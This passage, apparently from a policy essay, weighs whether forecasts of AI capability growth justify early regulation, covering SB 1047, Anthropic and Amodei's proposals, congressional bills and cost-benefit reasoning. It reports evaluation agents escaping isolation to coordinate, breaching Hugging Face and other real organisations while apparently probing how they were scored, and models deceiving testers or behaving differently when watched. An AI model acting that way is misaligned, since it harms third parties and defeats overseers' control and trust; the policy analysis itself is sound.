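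Three months later, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded from the agents' recorded reasoning that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

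At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, with some breaches dating back to April. These breaches showed that the models could break into systems outside a simulation. On 1 September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework.

These cases show that AI agents can break into some real organisations, but not how often an attack on a bank or a power grid would succeed. OpenAI's agents ran in very large numbers on the company's own computers, which few criminals could match. The breaches also came from accidents in testing, so they aren't evidence of how much AI has helped human attackers, and an advocate who had predicted a wave of AI-assisted crime by mid-2026 would need other evidence to support that prediction.

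### Why the gap differs between fields

In programming, practical effects trailed test scores by about a year, probably partly because the earlier models were weaker and partly because people were still learning how to use them. Models that did well on benchmarks in early 2025 slowed experts down, but by April 2026 at least one company had doubled its output of accepted code changes. Even then, most of the extra code had not turned into finished software that more people used.

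Hacking lacks many of the obstacles that caused the delay. The target is already on a computer, and the hacker often finds out at once whether an attempt worked. Nobody has to review the result or want to buy it, and a failed attempt may do the hacker little harm. In these respects, breaking into a poorly defended network resembles a benchmark task more than most paid work does. Laboratory biology is at the other extreme, since it requires manual skill and materials, and a mistake may not show up for days.

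Discounting all benchmark scores by the same amount, to allow for the difference between tests and reality, would therefore mislead a legislature. Forecasts based on benchmark scores are likely to give too early a date for a danger that depends on manual skill or human approval, as they seem to have done for novices in biology. They may be about right, or even too late, for a danger that AI can cause alone on a computer. Field studies are also slow. The results of METR's first programming trial came out in July 2025 and those of the biology trial in February 2026, and in both cases better models were already available.

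## How growth claims have been used in calls for regulation

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI disasters before any had happened. Its main requirement, according to Mowshowitz's post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* on his blog, thezvi, would have been that a company that spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow safety protocols for it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system. He also would not accept a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities. He was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to produce such an analysis, according to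 Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

The kind of forecast Newsom was asking for barely existed at the time. METR first published its time-horizon chart in March 2025, and the method behind the ECI dates from the same year. Even a good forecast would have answered only half of his objection. It may show when models will be able to do something dangerous, but not whether a law should treat a large model's harmless uses like its risky ones.

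Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that any suggestion the bill lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". He argued that AI was advancing very rapidly and that its risks were advancing with it. This is a loose form of the growth claim, with no measure, rate or date. Mowshowitz instead objected that Newsom had written that companies must adopt safety protocols, then vetoed a bill that mainly required them to do so.

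California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires companies to disclose their safety practices, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed it after considering the lessons of the first attempt. Newsom later commissioned another expert report. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes the report's proposals, which go well beyond disclosure. Companies would have to prove that they can shut their models down, the state could order them to do so, and state-licensed auditors would continuously oversee the largest developers.

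### Anthropic's eighteen months

In October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic cited models' rapid gains on benchmarks in *The case for targeted regulation* and wrote that governments should act "in the next eighteen months" because the window for preventing harm was "closing fast". It called for narrow rules aimed at the most serious risks.

Anthropic's reason for regulating soon differed slightly from the usual one. It warned that governments that delayed might end up with "knee-jerk regulation", which would slow progress and still fail to prevent harm. By this argument, delay leads legislators to write bad laws in a panic, even if those laws arrive in time to help.

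The eighteen months ended in April 2026. By then California, New York and Illinois had passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support, according to Amodei. Congress had passed nothing comparable. Months later, Representative Sara Jacobs said in KPBS's *AI industry leaders’ calling for more regulations sparks national debate* that there were "basically no statutory safeguards" at the federal level.

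Anthropic's warning looks well timed for hacking. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had taken over a simulated company network, and the first of the breaches that Anthropic later disclosed occurred that month. The timing is harder to judge for other dangers. A forecast that AI will be able to do something by April 2026 can be checked when that month comes, but a deadline for government action is harder to check because laws passed after it can still be useful. Amodei himself was proposing preventive laws in June and again in November.

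### METR's chart as an argument

Nguyen and Fithian say the chart influenced Bengio and Sanders before summer 2026, when the idea of a slowdown reached American front pages. They mention this only in passing, so their account is weak evidence of how much the chart mattered to either man.

Steinhardt, who writes about AI safety, compares METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere that helped to shape climate strategy. Advocates hope METR's chart can play a similar role in AI policy. But while physicists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, nobody can estimate how much harm a given time horizon will cause. Someone who shows the chart to a legislature therefore still has to argue separately that AI's ability to complete longer tasks leads to disaster.

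On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposal to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence and to temporarily pause advanced AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes part of their definition of superintelligence, which covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or could overthrow the US government.

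The case for the ban depends on a forecast, because the ban concerns systems that do not exist yet. In a Senate speech in December, Sanders defended it by saying it was "insane to continue building" a technology that many of the most knowledgeable people in the world consider uncontrollable. This appeal to experts does not depend on an estimate of how fast AI capabilities double, but it gives legislators who trust different experts little evidence to examine.

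### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

In an open letter, frontier lab employees wrote that the labs believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories called it "hard to predict exactly how much" this would speed up progress, but saw a real risk that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the letter on thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being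 Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. This makes the letter much less vulnerable than most growth arguments to doubts about the trend. The signatories gave no growth rate or date, and they treated the difficulty of forecasting as a reason to prepare. If AI progress stalls, the governments will have wasted some research and diplomacy.

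A month earlier, Anthropic had made a similar case from its own data in *When AI builds itself*. The company wanted developers, itself included, to be ready for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors. Critics doubted the company's forecast, according to the Scientific American headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Signatories differed on whether the letter was also a response to an incident. The text doesn't mention the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic, in endorsing the letter, pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement. But OpenAI had admitted its part in the breach only days before. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the breach seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies. One OpenAI employee who signed said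 that recent events had shown a need for more work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. Another, Jason Wolfe, thought preparation was urgent because many experts considered an "intelligence explosion" plausible within two years.

The signatories included many senior people but only a small share of the workforce. A tally that Mowshowitz quotes, which uses LinkedIn for the number of employees, gives these figures for the first evening:

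| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The tally can't show how many of the others disagreed, since some may not have heard of the letter or may not work on frontier models. About half of the signatures counted came from the company that had been warning loudest about self-improvement.

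Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubted that better security or oversight would help once AI systems were improving themselves. Soares and the signatories largely agree about where the trend leads but disagree about whether governments could still do anything useful at that point. A more accurate forecast of AI capabilities wouldn't settle that disagreement.

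OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they wanted the government involved because each company feared losing ground if it slowed down alone. The White House took a small step in this direction in September, when it agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline lets governments warn each other after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't slow AI development.

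### Amodei's changing demands

In 2026 Amodei published a series of essays that asked for progressively stronger rules. In the January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI’s cognitive capabilities" (quoted in Lockwood). He thought AI might be one or two years from building its own successors without help. Yet he asked for little regulation, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he considered laws requiring transparency "the right place to start".

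| Date in 2026 | Ability he predicted | When | What he said was already happening | Rule he wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | AI builds its successors by itself | 1 to 2 years | AI was increasingly speeding up AI research | Transparency |
| June | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 1 to 2 years, if scaling laws hold | Mythos Preview had exposed serious hacking risks | Compulsory testing and a power to block models |
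| September | A swarm of AI agents takes over the internet | 6 to 12 months | Progress had sped up, and agents had breached Hugging Face | Evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of progress |

Between January and June, Amodei's forecast hardly changed, but he went from asking companies to publish their safety practices to asking for the government to have the power to block their models. Part of the reason could be that less time was left, since five months is a large part of one to two years. Amodei himself says the reason is that the risks had become visible. The policy framework Anthropic released with his essay instead says transparency is insufficient because of "the rapid pace of acceleration". A legislator who rejected that trend could still accept the essay's argument for the same proposal, since it rests on observed risks.

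Under the June proposal, independent testers would check models for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Amodei compared the system to how the US government certifies aircraft. He thought AI might later need to be regulated more like nuclear material, but wrote, "I don’t think we should get ahead of ourselves".

Three months later, Amodei had decided that testing wasn't enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task.

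The evidence for the first reason was weaker at the time than his wording suggests. Anthropic publicly estimated in August that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. METR's study in the autumn partly supported him, since its central estimate was that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, but it didn't measure other companies.

Amodei's most alarming forecast combined the two reasons, using the breach as evidence of how agents might behave and the trend as evidence of what they will be able to do. He granted that the breach had hurt nobody and done little economic damage. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those in July but more capable could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

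Combining the trend with the breach makes a stronger argument than using either alone. The breach gives a reason to expect the agents to attack someone, which the trend does not, and the trend makes the breach harder to dismiss as minor. The conclusion still depends on how much more capable the agents would have to be. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about threefold in six months and eightfold in a year. Whether an eightfold longer horizon is enough to go from breaching one company to controlling the internet depends on how well millions of networks are defended, which no capability trend measures. The period he named runs from March to September 2027.

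He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first proposal.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023, when others were already calling for one. He said the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This complicates the case for acting early. If safety researchers need advanced models to learn anything, a slowdown before those models exist would be wasted, so a legislature can act too early as well as too late.

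### Who agreed and who objected

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, all endorsed the September essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

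Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the leading company proposed it. Amodei, however, had called on governments to make the first step compulsory for everyone. Karpf's objection applies better to the voluntary commitments that followed.

President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown on 14 September. WLRN reports that he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. He was worried that a hasty law would be a poor one, as Anthropic had been in 2024. Neither man's remarks addressed how fast AI capabilities are growing.

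Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accepted that AI was advancing quickly but drew the opposite conclusion to Amodei's. Four days before Amodei's essay appeared, he said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". The faster capabilities grow, the more a few months' lead is worth, so exponential growth can be a reason for speeding up as well as for slowing down. Bessent's argument also relies on forecasting what China would do and how far it would get. Amodei argues instead that the two countries should try to agree on limits.

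The administration had nevertheless restricted frontier models that summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Officials acted with few published rules and little transparency, but they responded to what models could already do, and it didn't take them years. The premise that governments will act too late is therefore much stronger for Congress than for an executive willing to use its existing powers.

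### The bills in Congress

By the time Johnson spoke, members of both parties had introduced or announced several bills, and others followed in the autumn. WLRN, KPBS and Kornbluh describe these proposals:

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits by licensed organisations, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
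| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require companies to be able to shut their advanced systems down |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence permanently |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have a federal standards agency develop ways to detect and control AI agents |
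| ATOMIC Act | Sara Jacobs (Democrat) | Have the national laboratories test AI for risks to nuclear security |
| Beyer–Jacobs bill | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs (Democrats) | Have testers assigned by the government check models before release or wide internal use |
| Kelly framework | Mark Kelly (Democrat) | Have technical and security agencies define levels of AI hazard within six months |

Gottheimer and Lawler cited the Hugging Face breach as proof that AI agents can launch attacks without people noticing. Jacobs relied mainly on tests in which she said agents had broken their rules or tried to deceive the companies running them. Sanders and Casar based their argument on a forecast. The other proposals can be defended by pointing either to what agents have already done or to forecasts of what they will do. For example, a working off switch would be useful against agents like those that got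 loose in July, and more useful if later agents were stronger.

The choice of argument matters most when a rule is burdensome. An off switch or a duty to report incidents costs a company relatively little, and the summer's events are probably enough to justify either. A pause on advanced development would sacrifice far greater benefits, and nothing that had happened by December 2026 was bad enough to justify that loss by itself, so people who want a pause have to argue from the growth trend.

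Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and Lieu and Moran introduced a separate bill the same day. The Frontier Act's system of licensed auditors is too elaborate for anyone to have devised it in a week, and the House left for its election break without passing either bill. Despite the timing, this does not appear to be the knee-jerk lawmaking that Anthropic had warned of.

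### From the accord to December

In late September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is named after an ability that AI doesn't have yet, but its main provisions concern internal and external auditors, who would also check the safety of present systems. It is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Kornbluh, who favours binding rules, regards it as the latest in a series of industry promises going back to an AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

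Amodei was more pleased with the accord, which he said recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Still, on 30 November he asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Democrats had just won control of Congress and will take over in January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his view that self-regulation isn't enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

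In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release. In November, he wanted companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and wanted regulators to be able to stop either. This change seems to reflect the summer's incidents. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. A law about releases wouldn't have applied to it, and the trend in capabilities did not show that a law should cover unreleased models.

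By contrast, Amodei's "speed limit" is based on a forecast. It would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors, and regulators could extend the wait. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that human researchers could use the time to study the new model. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which people have no part in building the next system. METR's study found that AI couldn't yet do the most important parts of that work alone. Amodei also said that Anthropic's decision to delay its next model was not a response to any incident.

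Other advocates were mixing the two kinds of evidence by then. In one essay, Kornbluh cites government investigators who got four chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Kornbluh also cites METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and a warning from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, of a "meaningful risk" that AI would take over within 6 to 12 months. The first is a test result, the second a measured trend and the third a prediction, so a sceptic could reject Christiano's prediction and still be troubled by the bomb plans.

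Kornbluh wants to address slow government by having Congress set agencies firm deadlines and write default rules that take effect if an agency misses them, as it once did for hazardous waste. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development instead. In December it launched a seven-figure campaign for a halt, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argued that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. However, Congress would first have to pass a law imposing the pause, unless the companies or the president agreed to one.

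Congress had no clear consensus in early December on which ideas a final law should contain, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The leading ideas included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. Members hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws. Amodei and the sponsors of the Beyer–Jacobs bill want federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Trump remained opposed to anything that might hold the industry back, although some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow it down.

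### What changed people's minds

Many advocates assume that people would support early rules if they understood exponential growth. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, warn that people underestimate AI because they expect linear change. The political record since 2023 offers some evidence on whether citing exponential growth persuades people.

Amodei's experience suggests that the argument from exponential growth persuaded few policymakers. He writes that he and others could see where the exponential was going but struggled to convince most politicians and companies, who saw AI as comparable to the latest consumer app. By his account, people became more willing to act in 2026, once the models' power and risks were undeniable. Most of the bills described above followed the Hugging Face breach, which fits his account.

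Years of forecasts may have prepared people to take the breach seriously. Without them, people might have treated a failure that did so little damage as an ordinary security problem. Other events at about the same time may also have influenced opinion. The heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Nat Purser, who lobbies for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she had become more hopeful about federal rules because the public was paying more attention and several states had passed laws of their own.

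In September 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". This reveals little about growth claims. A person can think AI is moving too fast because of a lost job or a news story about hackers, without knowing how quickly time horizons double. The result also doesn't show which rules people would support, or what they would give up for them.

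A better test would randomly assign people to see METR's chart, an account of the Hugging Face breach, or neither, and then ask them all about the same bill. If the chart raised support mainly among people who had expected slower growth, that would be good evidence that correcting a misunderstanding of exponentials changes what they want from government. If everyone who saw the chart became more worried, including those who already knew the growth rate, the cause might simply be that the chart looks frightening.

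## Whether a forecast can justify a rule

The last premise of the argument is that rules made after a dangerous ability arrives will come too late. But a law passed after a first attack may still prevent a second. The premise therefore supports acting early only if the first harm would be too great to accept, or if the technology would become much harder to control while lawmakers wait.

### Too little known, then too much fixed

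David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but at that stage "the need for [change] cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time they can tell what harm it does, too many people and businesses depend on it for change to be easy. Scholars call this the *Collingridge dilemma*. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that the dilemma is made worse by the *pacing problem*, which is that legal institutions can't keep up with technological change.

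*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become hard to change, whereas the evidence dilemma emphasises the harm that could happen while governments wait. It also includes the risk that bad rules can become as hard to remove as bad technology.

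Some of the evidence arrives slowly because companies keep it private, and some because models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. Meanwhile, AI is becoming entrenched. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, and that a few models underlie many applications in healthcare, finance and education, so fixing a fault in a model after release can disrupt all the applications that use it. *Open-weight* models are even harder to control because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone can copy and modify.

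*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) concludes that the case for strong intervention can become weaker as information improves. Closing a border, for example, does the most good before a virus has spread, when nobody knows how dangerous it is. The comparison fits an open-weight model, which its developer can't recall, but it fits less well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. In 2026, US officials got Anthropic to suspend two such models for several weeks without any new law.

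*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma. Governments can keep rules flexible enough to change as they learn, or they can try to predict a technology's effects early. People who cite AI growth to argue for regulation rely on prediction. Collingridge preferred flexibility. He thought societies should proceed by trial and error, in steps small enough that mistakes would do little harm and could be reversed.

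### How far a trend moves in two years

Suppose a law takes two years to pass and come into force. Over that period, a time horizon that doubles every four months doubles six times and grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every seven months doubles about 3.4 times and grows about 11-fold. If the best models could do 12-hour tasks when a legislator introduced the bill, at the faster rate they could do tasks of about 770 hours when it took effect, which is more than four months of full-time work. At the slower rate, they could do tasks of about 130 hours, or a little over three weeks of work.

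Fast growth makes both sides of the dilemma worse. A dangerous ability is more likely to arrive before the law does, and the law is more likely to describe systems nobody uses any more. An advocate who cites a four-month doubling time as a reason to hurry should therefore be less confident about exactly what the law should require.

### A worked decision

Whether to act early depends on the costs and the likely harm as well as on timing. Suppose a rule costs society 1 unit a year, and the choice is between having it for the next two years and not having it. During that time there is some chance of a harm of 50 units, which the rule would cut in half. The rule costs 2 units in total and saves 25 if the harm would otherwise have happened. It is worth having if

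chance of harm × 25 > 2

so the chance has to be above 8%. More generally,

break-even chance = cost / (harm × share prevented × share that can't be repaired)

The share that can't be repaired is 1 in the original example. Each of the other rows in the table changes only the assumptions shown.

| Assumption | Break-even chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Original example | 8% |
| The rule prevents 10% of the harm | 40% |
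| The rule costs 5 units a year | 40% |
| Half of the harm can be repaired afterwards | 16% |
| There is only a one-in-four chance that the rule addresses the right danger | 32% |
| The rule stays for ten years, though the danger exists only in the first two | 40% |
| The harm is 500 units | 0.8% |
| The rule prevents 10% of the harm and costs 5 units a year | Never worth it |

A rule can be a good idea even if the harm it addresses probably won't happen. But certainty about the harm doesn't justify a rule that would prevent too little of it to be worth the expense.

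The calculation doesn't require exponential growth. Someone who believed that AI had stopped improving, but that existing agents had a 5% chance of causing the harm each year, would put the chance over two years at almost 10% and support the rule.

The growth rate matters when it moves the estimated chance of harm across the break-even point. Suppose the dangerous ability is equally likely to appear during any of the next 20 doublings and, once it appears, has a one-in-three chance of causing the harm within the two years. With a four-month doubling time, six of the 20 doublings fall within the period, so the chance of harm is 10% and the rule is worth having. With a seven-month doubling time, the chance is just under 6%, which is too low to justify the rule. If the harm were 500 units, the rule would be worth having at either rate, so the legislature could ignore the dispute about doubling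 times.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this approach in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophes have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so a probability is only a forecaster's opinion, and these opinions differ by orders of magnitude. They add that the benefits lost to a restriction are also unknown. They also object that the calculation treats a loss of freedom as one more harm to be weighed, because they think the state needs a justification that people with different beliefs can't reasonably reject.

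The objection is persuasive against anyone who claims to know that the chance is 10% rather than 1%. But a legislature that refuses to estimate the chance still has to decide, and it can check which estimates would justify the rule. If estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, the rule in the example prevents between 0.025 and 2.5 units of harm on average. At a cost of 2 units, it is worth having only near the top of the range. A rule that prevented the same harm at a cost of 0.02 units would be worth having at any estimate in the range. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice to prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

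### Whether to wait and learn

The example compares having the rule with not having it, but a legislature could also wait for better evidence. Suppose legislators think the chance of harm over the two years is equally likely to be 20% or 2%, and that they will find out which after one year. The table shows the average harm prevented minus the cost of the rule. The last column assumes that growing capabilities put four-fifths of the risk in the second year.

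| Policy | Risk spread evenly | Most risk in second year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule for both years | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Start now, repeal after a year if the chance is 2% | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Wait a year, start only if the chance is 20% | 0.75 | 1.50 |

If the risk is spread evenly over time, the best policy is to adopt the rule now and be willing to drop it. But if most of the risk comes later, waiting is better because the rule would do little in the first year.

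Rapid growth puts more of the danger in the future, which by itself is a reason to wait and learn, though many advocates would expect the opposite. The urgency comes from slow lawmaking. The last row assumes that the legislature can bring in the rule as soon as the evidence arrives. If that takes two more years, waiting prevents no harm during the period, so it has no value. Whether waiting is too late therefore depends on how quickly a particular government can act and whether the evidence will appear before the harm does.

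### Compliance costs and lost benefits

Critics point out that rules are expensive. A City Journal commentary cites economist Will Rinehart's estimate that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. The highest figure is 44 times the lowest, so any cost used in the calculation above would be very uncertain. The commentary also says that current laws in California and Europe govern technology and data rather than AI specifically, so the estimate is a poor guide to what a rule for frontier developers would cost.

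Rinehart's figure for one federal reporting rule is more useful. He found that complying with it could take a business up to 1,140 hours, or about seven months of one employee's time. That would be a negligible burden for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model, but a significant one for a start-up with five employees.

The larger loss may be the benefits that people miss while they wait for a model. Someone who expects AI to become extremely capable should also expect it to be extremely useful, so people would lose more with each month of delay. An advocate of regulation who uses the growth trend to raise the estimated harm must also raise the estimated benefits.

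Early restrictions have sometimes threatened benefits that nobody could foresee. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, recalls that the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But rules can also help a technology spread. In their earlier essay, they say the number of registered drones rose rapidly after the US aviation regulator set clear requirements in 2016.

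### The wrong danger and the wrong models

Early rules may also target the wrong danger. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, notes that a change in AI methods can change the risks. Deep learning, the method behind current models, produced systems that are much harder to understand than simple algorithms but don't seem to pursue a fixed goal as single-mindedly as some early writers on AI risk feared. A law written around that fear would have missed the problem of systems that are hard to understand.

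Narayanan and Kapoor worry that rules lock in categories too soon. A law might class all use of AI in insurance as high-risk, although an insurer can use it to read scanned forms as well as to refuse claims. A law that recognises only "fully automated" and human decisions might discourage better forms of oversight that fall between them.

Technical thresholds also become outdated quickly. Many rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that these thresholds may become less effective because developers can now get more capability by giving a model more compute when it answers. Better algorithms also make the thresholds less effective. If the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as researchers estimated in 2024, then after two years a developer can match a model at the threshold with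 an eighth of the compute, and the rule would not cover the new model.

These are good reasons not to write detailed technical requirements into a statute, but weaker reasons to oppose rules that remain useful when the technology changes. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, doesn't depend on how developers train their models. Leicht recommends giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the field, which he thinks would work better than any fixed framework.

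He also warns that if advocates predict rapid progress and it stalls, politicians may stop listening to them. Investment could then return while governments were paying less attention, and developers could use computing power that had become much cheaper by then. His essay is from 2024, and no such stall had happened by late 2026. But his warning also applies to accurate forecasts. In the original example, a 10% chance of harm justifies the rule, yet nine times out of ten the harm does not happen. Unless advocates say this at the start, a correct forecast will usually look like a false alarm.

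### Resilience instead of prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should mostly prepare society to withstand harm (*resilience*) rather than try to keep dangerous abilities out of people's hands (*nonproliferation*). Resilience includes finding and fixing weaknesses in hospital computers, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and setting up early-warning systems. These measures work whether the attacker uses a frontier model, an old one, or no AI.

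They doubt that nonproliferation is practical for AI. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that comparable models become generally available within months of the most advanced ones. To prevent this, governments would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and the restrictions would have to become harsher as training became cheaper. If only a few companies could build powerful models, a single leak or failure could do more damage.

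In the later essay, they call an intervention "extraordinary", and so in need of a stronger justification, if it restricts an activity because of harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal process of government. They wrote the essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks such interventions may be necessary because AI develops abilities that even its makers don't expect.

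Their strongest argument is that a delay of a few months is valuable mainly if someone uses it to improve defences. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time, and regard voluntary testing as a mild measure. Their optimism about security depends on defenders having the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. They admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the transition is unlikely to be smooth.

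Resilience is a weaker answer to accidents inside AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule requiring OpenAI to contain its agents would burden the company responsible for the harm, so it would fail at most part of Kapoor and Narayanan's test.

Work on resilience also has to start early. A hospital can't replace its computer systems in the week after a new model comes out, so somebody has to pay for the work before the attacks happen. Forecasts can help justify that spending, just as they can help justify a restriction. But justifying stronger defences takes much less confidence in the trend, because they are useful even if AI stops improving. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute governments' neglect of resilience to politics, since it requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide funding, while a president can act alone to restrict a company.

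People with very different expectations of AI can support similar policies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* strongly rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as an ordinary tool but says their policy conclusions may be right. It reasons that if AI is exceptional, slowing a country's defences while its adversaries improve their attacks would be especially dangerous.

### The demand for evidence first

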